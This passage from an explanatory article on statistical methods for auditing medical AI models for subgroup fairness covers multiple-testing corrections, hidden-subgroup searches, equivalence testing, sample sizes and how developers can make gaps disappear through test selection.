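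Testing only the largest gap after looking at all of them still counts as testing them all. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of automated content moderation, therefore tests every pair of groups and applies the Holm correction. This becomes difficult with many groups, since the 89 groups formed by sex, age and race in the example make 3,916 pairs.

The number of tests also determines how many shuffles a permutation test needs. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit procedure on simulated patients with 16 diseases and 15 attributes, such as income, insurance and race. This made 240 tests of one fairness measure, each with 5,000 shuffles, so no p-value could be below 0.0002. A Bonferroni correction would have set the limit at 0.00021, which a result could only just meet. Testing the paper's three combinations of attributes as well would have made 288 tests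 and lowered the limit to 0.00017, which no result could have met.

Roy and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg, and 194 of the 240 tests were significant. Because the simulation contained so many real gaps, the p-value cutoff rose to about 0.04, and the correction hardly changed the results. They did not test the combinations because they had not fixed a minimum group size in advance. The combinations had the largest gaps, but the smallest groups averaged fewer than ten positive cases.

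### Safety screens and formal findings

Every correction lowers statistical power. At the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, the power to detect a true gap of 0.15 in the invented audit falls from 0.30 to 0.08. With the majority's results unchanged, a one-tailed Fisher's test at 0.05 becomes significant when the model misses 7 of the 20 cases in the small group. To reach significance in a family of ten tests, the model has to miss 9 cases. In a family of 240, it has to miss 11, which is a sensitivity of 0.45.

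This is rarely acceptable in a safety screen. If a false alarm means a few days of checking records and a missed gap leaves patients with undetected disease, the auditor should accept more false alarms. Benjamini-Hochberg suits this purpose, and the level does not have to be 0.05. At a false discovery rate of 20%, it flags seven of the ten groups in the table, including the small group from the invented audit. The report should then call the flagged groups candidates for follow-up and state the rate. Holm is more suitable if one significant result will lead directly to a public accusation or the withdrawal of a product.

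Cherian and Candès make a similar distinction. They control the false discovery rate when flagging groups for which a model performs badly. They also certify groups for which it performs well, and there they control the stricter family-wise error rate, because a false certificate of fairness can do more damage than a false flag.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) developed separate tests for formal findings and screening. Both check whether a gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor set in advance. When a group's gap exactly equals the tolerance and the sample is large, the more sensitive screening test flags the group 12.6% of the time with the settings in their simulations, compared with 5% for the formal test.

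Their goal is sensible, but the screening test seems a poor way to achieve it. Part of its statistic compares two halves of the same group, which gives no information about a gap between groups. As a result, the test flags about 5% of groups even when their gaps are far below the tolerance. Raising the significance level of an ordinary one-sided test is simpler and works better. At the 12.6% level, that test would flag very few groups with gaps that small. By the formulas of Tang and colleagues, it would also detect a gap one standard error above the tolerance 44% of the time, compared with 38% for the screening test.

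### One margin for all groups

An auditor who wants intervals rather than p-values can use the bootstrap to build simultaneous intervals, meaning that in 95% of audits every interval contains its true value. In each resample, the auditor takes each group's gap, subtracts that group's observed gap, and divides by its standard error. The auditor then keeps the largest absolute value across groups. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of these largest values, the interval for each group is its observed gap plus or minus $c$ standard errors.

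With ten separate groups, $c$ is about 2.80, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.81. In the invented audit, the interval for the gap widens from (−0.06, 0.36) to (−0.14, 0.44). The bootstrap improves on Bonferroni more when groups overlap, because their deviations rise and fall together. If all ten groups were nearly identical, $c$ would be close to 1.96.

Cherian and Candès extended this idea to very large collections of overlapping groups. Let $P_G$ be group $G$'s share of the test patients and $\hat\epsilon_G$ its observed gap, for example its miss rate minus the overall miss rate. The simple version of their method finds a lower bound for every group's true gap:

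1. Draw a resample of the whole test set, and compute each group's gap $\epsilon^*_G$ and share $P^*_G$ in it.
2. For each group, compute $P_G\,P^*_G\,(\epsilon^*_G - \hat\epsilon_G)$, and keep the largest of these values.
3. Repeat this many times, and let $t^*$ be the 95th percentile of the values kept.
4. The lower bound for each group is $\hat\epsilon_G - t^*/P_G^2$.

Step 2 multiplies by the shares because the gaps of tiny groups vary so much between resamples that the bootstrap cannot estimate their largest deviation. This shrinks the deviations, but step 4 has to undo the multiplication. A group with 5% of the patients therefore gets a margin 100 times as wide as that of a group with 50%. If the large group's margin is 0.05, the small group's is 5, which is useless for a rate that cannot exceed 1.

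An ordinary standard error would be only about three times as large for the small group. To get closer to this ratio, the rescaled version divides each value in step 2 by

$$s_G = \max(P_G,\, p_{\min})^{3/2} \times \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results. The lower bound becomes $\hat\epsilon_G - t^* s_G/P_G^2$. For groups larger than $p_{\min}$, the margin is then proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{P_G}$, as it is for a standard error, so the method in effect uses the largest standardized deviation. Below $p_{\min}$, which was 1% of the data in their experiments, the margin again grows much faster. Cherian and Candès recommend using one $\sigma$ for all groups, because estimating it separately in each group can make the bounds less reliable.

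They tested both versions on a simulated model whose errors grow with an input variable, treating 55 overlapping ranges of that variable as groups. The bounds were meant to hold for all groups at once in 90% of trials. Power here is the share of groups with an average squared error below 0.5 that the method could confirm were below that threshold.

| Test set size | Coverage, simple | Power, simple | Coverage, rescaled | Power, rescaled |
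|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 4% | 84% | 15% |
| 400 | 86% | 15% | 84.5% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 38% | 88% | 74% |

Rescaling increased power by a factor of about two or more at every sample size. With 200 observations, the rescaled bounds failed in 19% of trials, almost twice the intended rate, though Cherian and Candès call the shortfall in coverage minimal. The method corrects for the number of groups, but each group still needs enough patients.

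They examined false positive rates in COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, for 6,781 defendants grouped by race, sex and age. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10% to flag groups whose rate was at least five percentage points above average. Earlier work had focused on race, but this audit flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

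### Subgroups that the data suggested

An auditor may also search the results for groups with many errors. Sutariya and Petersen call it a common malpractice to choose which subgroups to test after seeing their results. If an auditor looks at 50 separate groups with no real gaps and tests only the worst one, the test will be significant at 0.05 in 92% of audits. Correcting for 50 tests would solve this. But a clustering algorithm or decision tree searches too many possible groups to count, so the number of tests to correct for is unknown.

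The usual solution is to find the groups in one set of patients and test them in another set that shares no patients with the first. The groups are then fixed before the second set is used, so the correction for multiple testing only has to cover the groups tested there. Cherian and Candès suggest fitting a decision tree on one part of the data and testing its final branches on the rest.

Splitting the data between the search and the test reduces the test's power. If half of the patients in the invented audit were used for the search, the small group would have ten cases left for the test, and the power to detect a gap of 0.15 would fall from 0.30 to 0.17. An auditor who can describe all the candidate groups in advance, for example as every possible age range, can use simultaneous bounds and avoid the split.

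### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for groups that no recorded attribute defines. They trained a model on 80% of 223,228 chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. A clustering algorithm then divided another 10% of the images into 15 groups, using the model's scores and image features from CLIP, a general-purpose network. Finally, they assigned the last 10%, or 22,281 images, to these groups.

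In this final set, they compared each group with all other images. They used z-tests for proportions and DeLong's method for AUROC, with a Bonferroni correction. Sensitivity differed significantly in 7 of the 15 groups, specificity in 10 and accuracy in 11. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

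| Group | Common features | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5 | High model scores | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | High model scores, pacemakers | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A14 | Tubes and other support devices | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The search for groups was properly separated from the testing, so chance in the search cannot explain the gaps. However, the clustering used the model's scores, which can explain many of them. If a group consisted of exactly the patients a model flags, its sensitivity would be 1 and its specificity 0, however fair the model was. Group A5 comes close to this because the model flags nearly all of its images, so its accuracy of 0.61 is the share of those images with an enlarged heart. Likewise, groups with mostly low scores must have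 low sensitivity.

Even the AUROC gap in A5, the only significant one in the study, is partly an effect of this selection. For example, a model whose scores are normally distributed in both cases and non-cases might have an overall AUROC of 0.86. If it flags 80% of cases and 25% of non-cases, its AUROC among the flagged patients is 0.74, because the easily recognised non-cases are excluded. Clustering on image features without the scores would show more clearly whether the model fails on a particular kind of patient.

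The tests also count images rather than patients, and Bissoto and colleagues describe no adjustment for patients with several X-rays, so some of the p-values are probably too small. There is better evidence that the method can find meaningful groups. When the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays and trained a model that relied on them, the clustering separated all four combinations of marks. It also drew attention to pacemakers in A10. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. However, there were only 200 such images, so each figure has a standard error of about three points or more.

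### Making a gap disappear

Most researchers are tempted to produce significant results, but a developer whose model is under audit would usually prefer none. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe how someone could select attributes or measures until a model looks fair, or until it looks unfair if that is the aim. They demonstrated this on a US survey of medical spending, with a model that predicts how much health care people use. The survey has 134 yes-or-no attributes. These are the gaps by race, in percentage points:

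| Measure | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Share of people flagged | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

Meding and Hagendorff use the table to show why corrections are important, since an accuser could otherwise search 134 attributes for one with a gap. But the same correction could help a developer dismiss the race gap. The error rate gap has a p-value of about 0.0007 and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 70 tests. It loses significance only because the family of tests also includes attributes that nobody expected to matter. An auditor who had named race in advance as one of a few main attributes would have reported the gap.

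An auditor can hide gaps under any of the four corrections by padding the family with extra tests. Adding 90 tests with p-values over 0.05 to the ten listed above would leave none of the ten significant. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, padding can also make a gap significant. Adding ten tests of already known gaps, with p-values near zero, would move the p-value of 0.035 from rank 6 of 10 to rank 16 of 20. Its limit would rise from 0.030 to 0.040, making the gap significant. Holm would still flag the same three of the original ten groups.

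Choosing a measure for its result is harder to prevent, because correcting for multiple tests doesn't address it. Of the 12 measures that Meding and Hagendorff computed for race, 8 indicated bias against Black people and 4 indicated bias against White people. All of these measures are legitimate, so a developer could choose to report only those with convenient results. The audit plan should therefore specify the attributes, measures and families as well as the test, and justify the choice of measure by the harm that matters in the clinic. Publishing uncorrected intervals beside the corrected ones lets readers see which findings the correction removed.

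### Auditing a deployed model repeatedly

Repeated audits of the same model over time also form a family of tests. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors whose output at each step is correct with high probability from monitors whose outputs are, with high probability, all correct. An ordinary 95% interval recomputed every month is the first kind, but a hospital that will act as soon as any interval excludes zero needs the second.

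The betting test described earlier provides this, but its guarantee makes significance harder to reach. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies a similar test to an old trial with 100 patients per arm, in which 7% died in one arm and 1% in the other. The evidence, which corresponds to the gambler's wealth, peaked at 15.3, equivalent to a p-value of 0.065. A one-sided level of 0.025 requires 40. Fisher's exact test on the final counts gives a p-value of 0.032, and its mid-p version gives 0.018, so being able to check the results at any time made the p-value two to four times as large.

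Adding more groups requires fewer extra patients. For five groups, Chugg and colleagues arrange the groups in a list and run four games, one for each pair of neighbours. This raises the required wealth from 20 to 80. Because a successful gambler's wealth grows exponentially, the number of cases needed from each group rises only from roughly 90 to about 135 for sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.70. The choice of pairs matters more. If sensitivity falls in equal steps from 0.85 to 0.70 over four groups, neighbours differ by only 0.05, and detecting that gap takes about nine times as many patients as detecting a gap of 0.15. Comparing every group with the majority avoids this problem and takes the same number of games.

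The test also works when the model changes. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test kept its false positive rate within its intended limit, while repeated permutation tests with halved significance levels sometimes exceeded theirs. The shuffling in a permutation test relies on early and late patients being interchangeable, which is no longer true after the model changes.

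Hospitals may prefer a control chart, which is simpler but depends on a good baseline. Roy and colleagues simulated one that tracked a fairness gap between insurance groups in windows of 1,200 patients. The chart added up how far each window's gap exceeded the baseline average, after subtracting an allowance of 0.005, and raised an alarm when the sum passed a threshold. At their reference setting, it gave 27 false alarms and missed 8 real changes. These errors depended much more on the particular sample of simulated patients than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set of patients did not work on another.

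The short baseline is a likely reason. The reported thresholds imply that the gap varied between windows with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the average over the eight baseline windows has a standard error of 0.018, more than three times the allowance. If the baseline is too low by one standard error, the sum grows by 0.013 per window even if the model doesn't change, and reaches the average threshold after about 23 windows. Reducing the standard error to the size of the allowance would take more than 100 baseline windows, or over 120,000 patients.

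## What a non-significant gap does and does not show

Small subgroups and corrections for multiple testing both make it harder for a gap to reach significance, so many audits end with a list of non-significant comparisons. Such a list doesn't show that the gaps are small, because a p-value of 0.4 could come from a gap of 0.01 in a large group or 0.20 in a tiny one. Developers still often present it as reassurance. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a study of software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, has a table labelled "AI bias" with p-values for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, all non-significant.

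A non-significant result is stronger evidence against a gap when the test has more power. In the invented audit, the power is 0.30 for a true gap of 0.15, so the probability of a non-significant result is 0.70 if that gap exists and 0.95 if there is no gap. An auditor who thought these two cases equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of no gap at 58%. With 80% power, it would be 83%.

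This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant, but the counts themselves are evidence of a gap. A model with a sensitivity of 0.70 in the small group would detect exactly 14 of 20 cases in 19% of audits, compared with 5% for a sensitivity of 0.85. The counts therefore favour 0.70 over 0.85 by a factor of about four, which is the most they can favour any value over 0.85, because 0.70 fits them best. An auditor who took this non-significant result as a sign of equal performance would be drawing the opposite conclusion to the one the counts support.

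### How many cases an audit needs

A two-sided test at the 0.05 level is significant when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Over repeated audits, the observed gap scatters around the true gap, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With $n$ cases in each group, the standard error is $\sqrt{[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives

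$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1275 + 0.1875)}{0.10^2} \approx 250$$

for sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.75. If one patient in ten has the disease, the auditor needs about 2,500 patients per group.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general formula that includes a tolerance. To show that a gap exceeds 0.05 when it is really 0.10, the auditor divides by $(0.10-0.05)^2$ instead of $0.10^2$ and needs about 1,000 cases per group. The paper also derives the best split of patients between the groups. For sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.75, 45% of patients should come from the first group and 55% from the second, which requires only about 1% fewer patients than equal groups. If the disease were half as common in the second group, however, 63% of the patients should come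 from that group.

In the invented audit, the group sizes are already fixed at 240 and 20 cases. The smallest gap it could detect with 80% power is 0.32, which means a sensitivity of 0.53 in the small group. (Multiplying the earlier standard error of 0.105 by 2.80 gives only 0.29, but the standard error grows as sensitivity falls towards 0.5.) Even an unlimited number of majority cases would lower the detectable gap only to 0.31. A Bonferroni correction raises it:

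| Number of tests | Detectable gap in the invented audit | Cases per group to detect 0.75 against 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 250 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 420 |
| 650 | 0.52 | 720 |

With ten tests, the audit could reliably detect the gap only if the model missed more than half of the small group's cases. An auditor who can still choose the sample size can offset the extra tests by collecting more cases, since 650 tests require less than three times as many cases as one test.

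### Critical values and detectable gaps

For each test in their study of medical imaging models, Lotfinia and colleagues report a critical value, roughly the observed gap needed for a p-value below 0.05. To calculate it, they resample as if all groups performed equally, then add 1.645 standard deviations of the resulting best-worst gaps to their average. For race gaps in AUROC at CheXpert, the median critical value was 0.065 and the median observed gap was 0.034. When they compared patients only within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band, the median critical value rose to 0.143, so even a large gap could have been non-significant.

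A critical value is smaller than the gap a test can reliably detect. If the true gap between two groups equals the critical value, the observed gap falls below it about half the time, so the power is about 50%. In the invented audit, the critical value is 0.21 and the gap detectable with 80% power is 0.32. This relation is less exact for the gap between the best and worst groups, because chance inflates that gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues halved the noise in their experiment with shuffled race labels, the median AUROC gap fell from 0.078 to 0.042 and the share of significant results fell from 64% to 25%.

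Their critical values also leave out the correction for the number of models, which matters for the finding that no model had a significant race gap in AUROC within either hospital. The correction covered 416 models at each hospital. With 1,000 resamples, no p-value could be below about 0.001, while the Benjamini-Hochberg limit at rank $k$ was $0.05k/416$, which first reaches 0.001 at rank 9. The procedure could therefore find either no significant gaps or at least nine, so it would have missed a gap confined to a few models. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend testing for equivalence in larger cohorts.

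### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the auditor chooses the largest tolerable gap in advance and asks whether the data rule out anything larger. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, propose this approach for medical AI. If $d$ is the observed gap and $\delta$ the margin, the auditor runs two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level and declares equivalence if both of these conditions hold:

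$$d + 1.645\,SE < \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad d - 1.645\,SE > -\delta$$

This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A 90% interval is enough because the true gap can lie beyond only one of the two margins, and the test at that margin has a 5% error rate.

A non-inferiority test uses only the first condition. It checks whether the small group could be worse off by $\delta$ or more, but not whether it could be better off.

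The invented audit does not show equivalence at a margin of 0.05, because its 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.32. It does not show a gap either, because its 95% interval includes zero. The audit never had a realistic chance of showing equivalence at this margin. Even if the model had detected 17 of the 20 cases, which would have made the observed gap zero, the 90% interval would have run from −0.14 to 0.14.

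The table gives the number of cases per group needed for 80% power if the true sensitivity is 0.85 in both groups.

| Margin | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 870 | 630 |
| 0.10 | 220 | 160 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 70 |

In a very large audit, a gap can be both significant and within the margin. If a model detects 8,500 of 10,000 cases in one group and 8,300 of 10,000 in the other, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is real, but an auditor with a margin of 0.05 would call it tolerable.

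### Choosing the margin

Watson and colleagues demonstrate their method with a margin from US employment practice, the four-fifths rule, under which an employer may be investigated if it selects one group less than 80% as often as another. The researchers use this margin only to allow comparison with other research, and stress that a margin for medicine should be chosen on clinical and ethical grounds.

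The rule suits medicine poorly. In the invented audit, the ratio of the two sensitivities is 0.70/0.85 = 0.82, which passes, yet the model misses cases twice as often in the small group (0.30 against 0.15). The choice between sensitivity and miss rate also affects sample size. In Watson and colleagues' standard scenario, an equivalence test requires about 1,200 patients for a sensitivity of 0.75, but about 11,100 for the corresponding miss rate of 0.25. Setting a margin for the difference instead of the ratio avoids this problem, because the difference between groups is the same size for sensitivity and miss rate.

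Clinicians may think in numbers of patients. If a model detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another, the ratio of sensitivities is exactly 0.80, but few clinicians would accept 19 more missed cancers. If they would accept at most five more per 100, the margin for the difference in sensitivity is 0.05. The strictest margin should apply to sensitivity when missed cases are the greater danger, and to FPR or precision when unnecessary follow-up is.

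A model may be unable to meet a strict margin on every measure. In a colorectal cancer dataset that Watson and colleagues use, the cancer returned in 13.1% of non-White patients and 9.5% of White patients. A model with equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups would have a precision of 0.167 for non-White patients and 0.122 for White patients, a ratio of 1.36.

Singh and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the disparity in care before the model was introduced. Hospitals can measure this disparity, but if doctors already miss many more cases in one group, the tolerance would allow the model to do the same. It is safer to treat the existing disparity as an upper limit on the tolerance.

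The developer should not set the margin alone, because a wide margin lets almost any model pass. Clinicians who treat the disease and patients from the affected groups can better judge what is tolerable. In practice, developers may set the margin themselves. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how the company Anterior adopted tolerance-based evaluation for software that handles prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment). Whoever sets the margin should do so before seeing the results.

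### Medical audits that set a margin

Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, audited a model that detects airflow obstruction from chest X-rays. They set an equivalence margin of 0.05 in advance and made 54 comparisons by sex, age and ethnicity (inferred from surnames). After a Holm correction, 13 gaps were significant, and no comparison showed equivalence.

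The test set was too small to show that sensitivity gaps were within the 0.05 margin. It had 708 patients, and even the comparison between women and men, which used all of them, gave a 95% interval of about 0.00 to 0.17 for the gap. An observed gap of zero would still have had a 95% interval of about ±0.085 and a 90% interval of about ±0.07. A third of the comparisons were of likelihood ratios, for which an absolute margin of 0.05 makes little sense, since the positive likelihood ratio ranged from 1.3 to 4.6 across the groups.

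Nashnoush and colleagues attribute the lack of equivalence to limited precision rather than broad disparities. This explanation fits the results for Black patients, who had only 107 exams and a sensitivity interval from 0.52 to 1.00, but not those for Asian patients. Sensitivity was 0.43 for Asian patients and 0.75 for White patients, a highly significant gap.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared the AI with the first human reader within each subgroup, using a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points. The AI failed the test for sensitivity in two subgroups. In one of them, women from the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the interval ran from −10 to 24 points. Failing a non-inferiority test therefore doesn't prove worse performance. An AI could also pass this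 test by matching the human reader in every subgroup, which would preserve any existing gaps between subgroups.

A company study of breast density grading, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024), shows how a faulty equivalence test can make a model look fair. Khara, Trivedi and colleagues set a margin of two percentage points for accuracy gaps between races. They used two one-sided t-tests and calculated the p-values from 1,000 bootstrap samples. If they treated the resampled values as observations, as their description suggests, the tests would indicate equivalence for almost any observed gap below the margin.

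Khara and colleagues trained one version of their model only on White women. Its accuracy was 80.2% for Black women and 82.0% for White women. Even if every exam were independent, the 90% interval for this gap would run from 1.0 to 2.6 points, which is not within the margin. Khara and colleagues nevertheless report that the tests confirmed equitable performance across models and racial groups.

### The burden of proof

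When data are scarce, the auditor's decision about a model depends on what the auditor presumes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* compares an optimist, who presumes the model is fair, with a pessimist, who presumes it is not. Both test whether performance reaches a fixed standard in every group, rather than whether it is equal across groups. The optimist rejects the model only if some group's 90% interval lies entirely below the standard. The pessimist accepts it only if every group's interval lies entirely above the standard.

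Suppose the invented audit requires a sensitivity of 0.80. The small group's 90% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.87, so the model passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. If the developer then collects more data and the model detects 56 of 80 cases, the sensitivity is still 0.70, but the interval narrows to 0.62–0.78 and the model fails both tests. The optimist's test therefore gives a developer who suspects a problem a reason to stop at 20 cases.

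Himmelreich and colleagues find a similar incentive in a fairness criterion by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap by its share of the data. A gap of 0.70 in a group with 1% of the data counts as 0.007. If the developer collected data until the group's share was 20%, the same gap would count as 0.14.

The pessimist's rule encourages data collection, but it can block good models. If the true sensitivity is 0.85 and the standard is 0.80, a group needs about 315 cases for an 80% chance of passing. With ten separate groups of that size, all ten would pass in only 11% of audits. Himmelreich and colleagues estimate that combining attributes such as ethnicity and nationality could produce 2,592 subgroups in a European audit, and many of them would never have 315 cases. A hospital might then withhold a model that works better for those patients than their current care.

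They tested the incentives on 18 public datasets by training models on 10%, 20%, ..., 100% of the data from the group that determined the result. The optimist's measure generally rose with more data, which they take as a sign that the optimist's rule does not discourage data collection after all.

The experiment does not settle the question, because it varied the training data. More training data can improve a model, but testing a finished model on more patients only narrows the interval, as in the example with 80 cases. The researchers also measured accuracy on all members of a group, including those in the training data, so memorised cases may have inflated the results. Some groups contained only one or two people.

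A reasonable compromise is to place the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim. Singh and colleagues recommend a test for unfairness in external audits, and note that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the hypotheses so they can conclude that the model is fair. Under this compromise, a critic who alleges a gap would need a significant result, and a developer who advertises equal performance would need to show equivalence. But a developer could avoid the burden by making no claim, as the FDA's draft guidance allows. Regulators could close this loophole by requiring a minimum number of cases from each major group, whatever the result, so that developers gain nothing by collecting fewer.

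### Ways to get more evidence

The most direct option is to recruit more patients from the small group. With the majority's 240 cases unchanged, the invented audit would need about 90 small-group cases instead of 20 to detect a gap of 0.15 with 80% power. At a disease frequency of 10%, that means 700 more patients from the group. If the group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, ordinary recruitment would have to include 14,000 people to find those 700, so targeted recruitment takes much less work. Selecting patients who already have a diagnosis takes even less work and is suitable for estimating sensitivity, provided that their disease is as hard to detect as it is in routine care, but it cannot be used to estimate the model's precision in practice.

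A developer can also move patients from the training set to the test set. Khara and colleagues used all 1,570 Asian participants for testing, about two and a half times as many as the usual 40% test split would have provided. But the model then learns nothing from those patients, which could worsen its performance for them.

Even large screening programmes may have too few cases at a single site. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Pooling data from several hospitals can help if the auditor calculates the gap within each hospital before averaging.

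The remaining option is to wait. If the small group produces 20 cases a year, reaching 90 takes another three and a half years. Longer follow-up also improves the labels, because some patients whom doctors first recorded as healthy turn out to have had the disease. But the developer may update the model in the meantime, and the new cases would then measure the performance of a different system. If the hospital already uses the model, an undetected gap could also harm patients in the small group during the wait.
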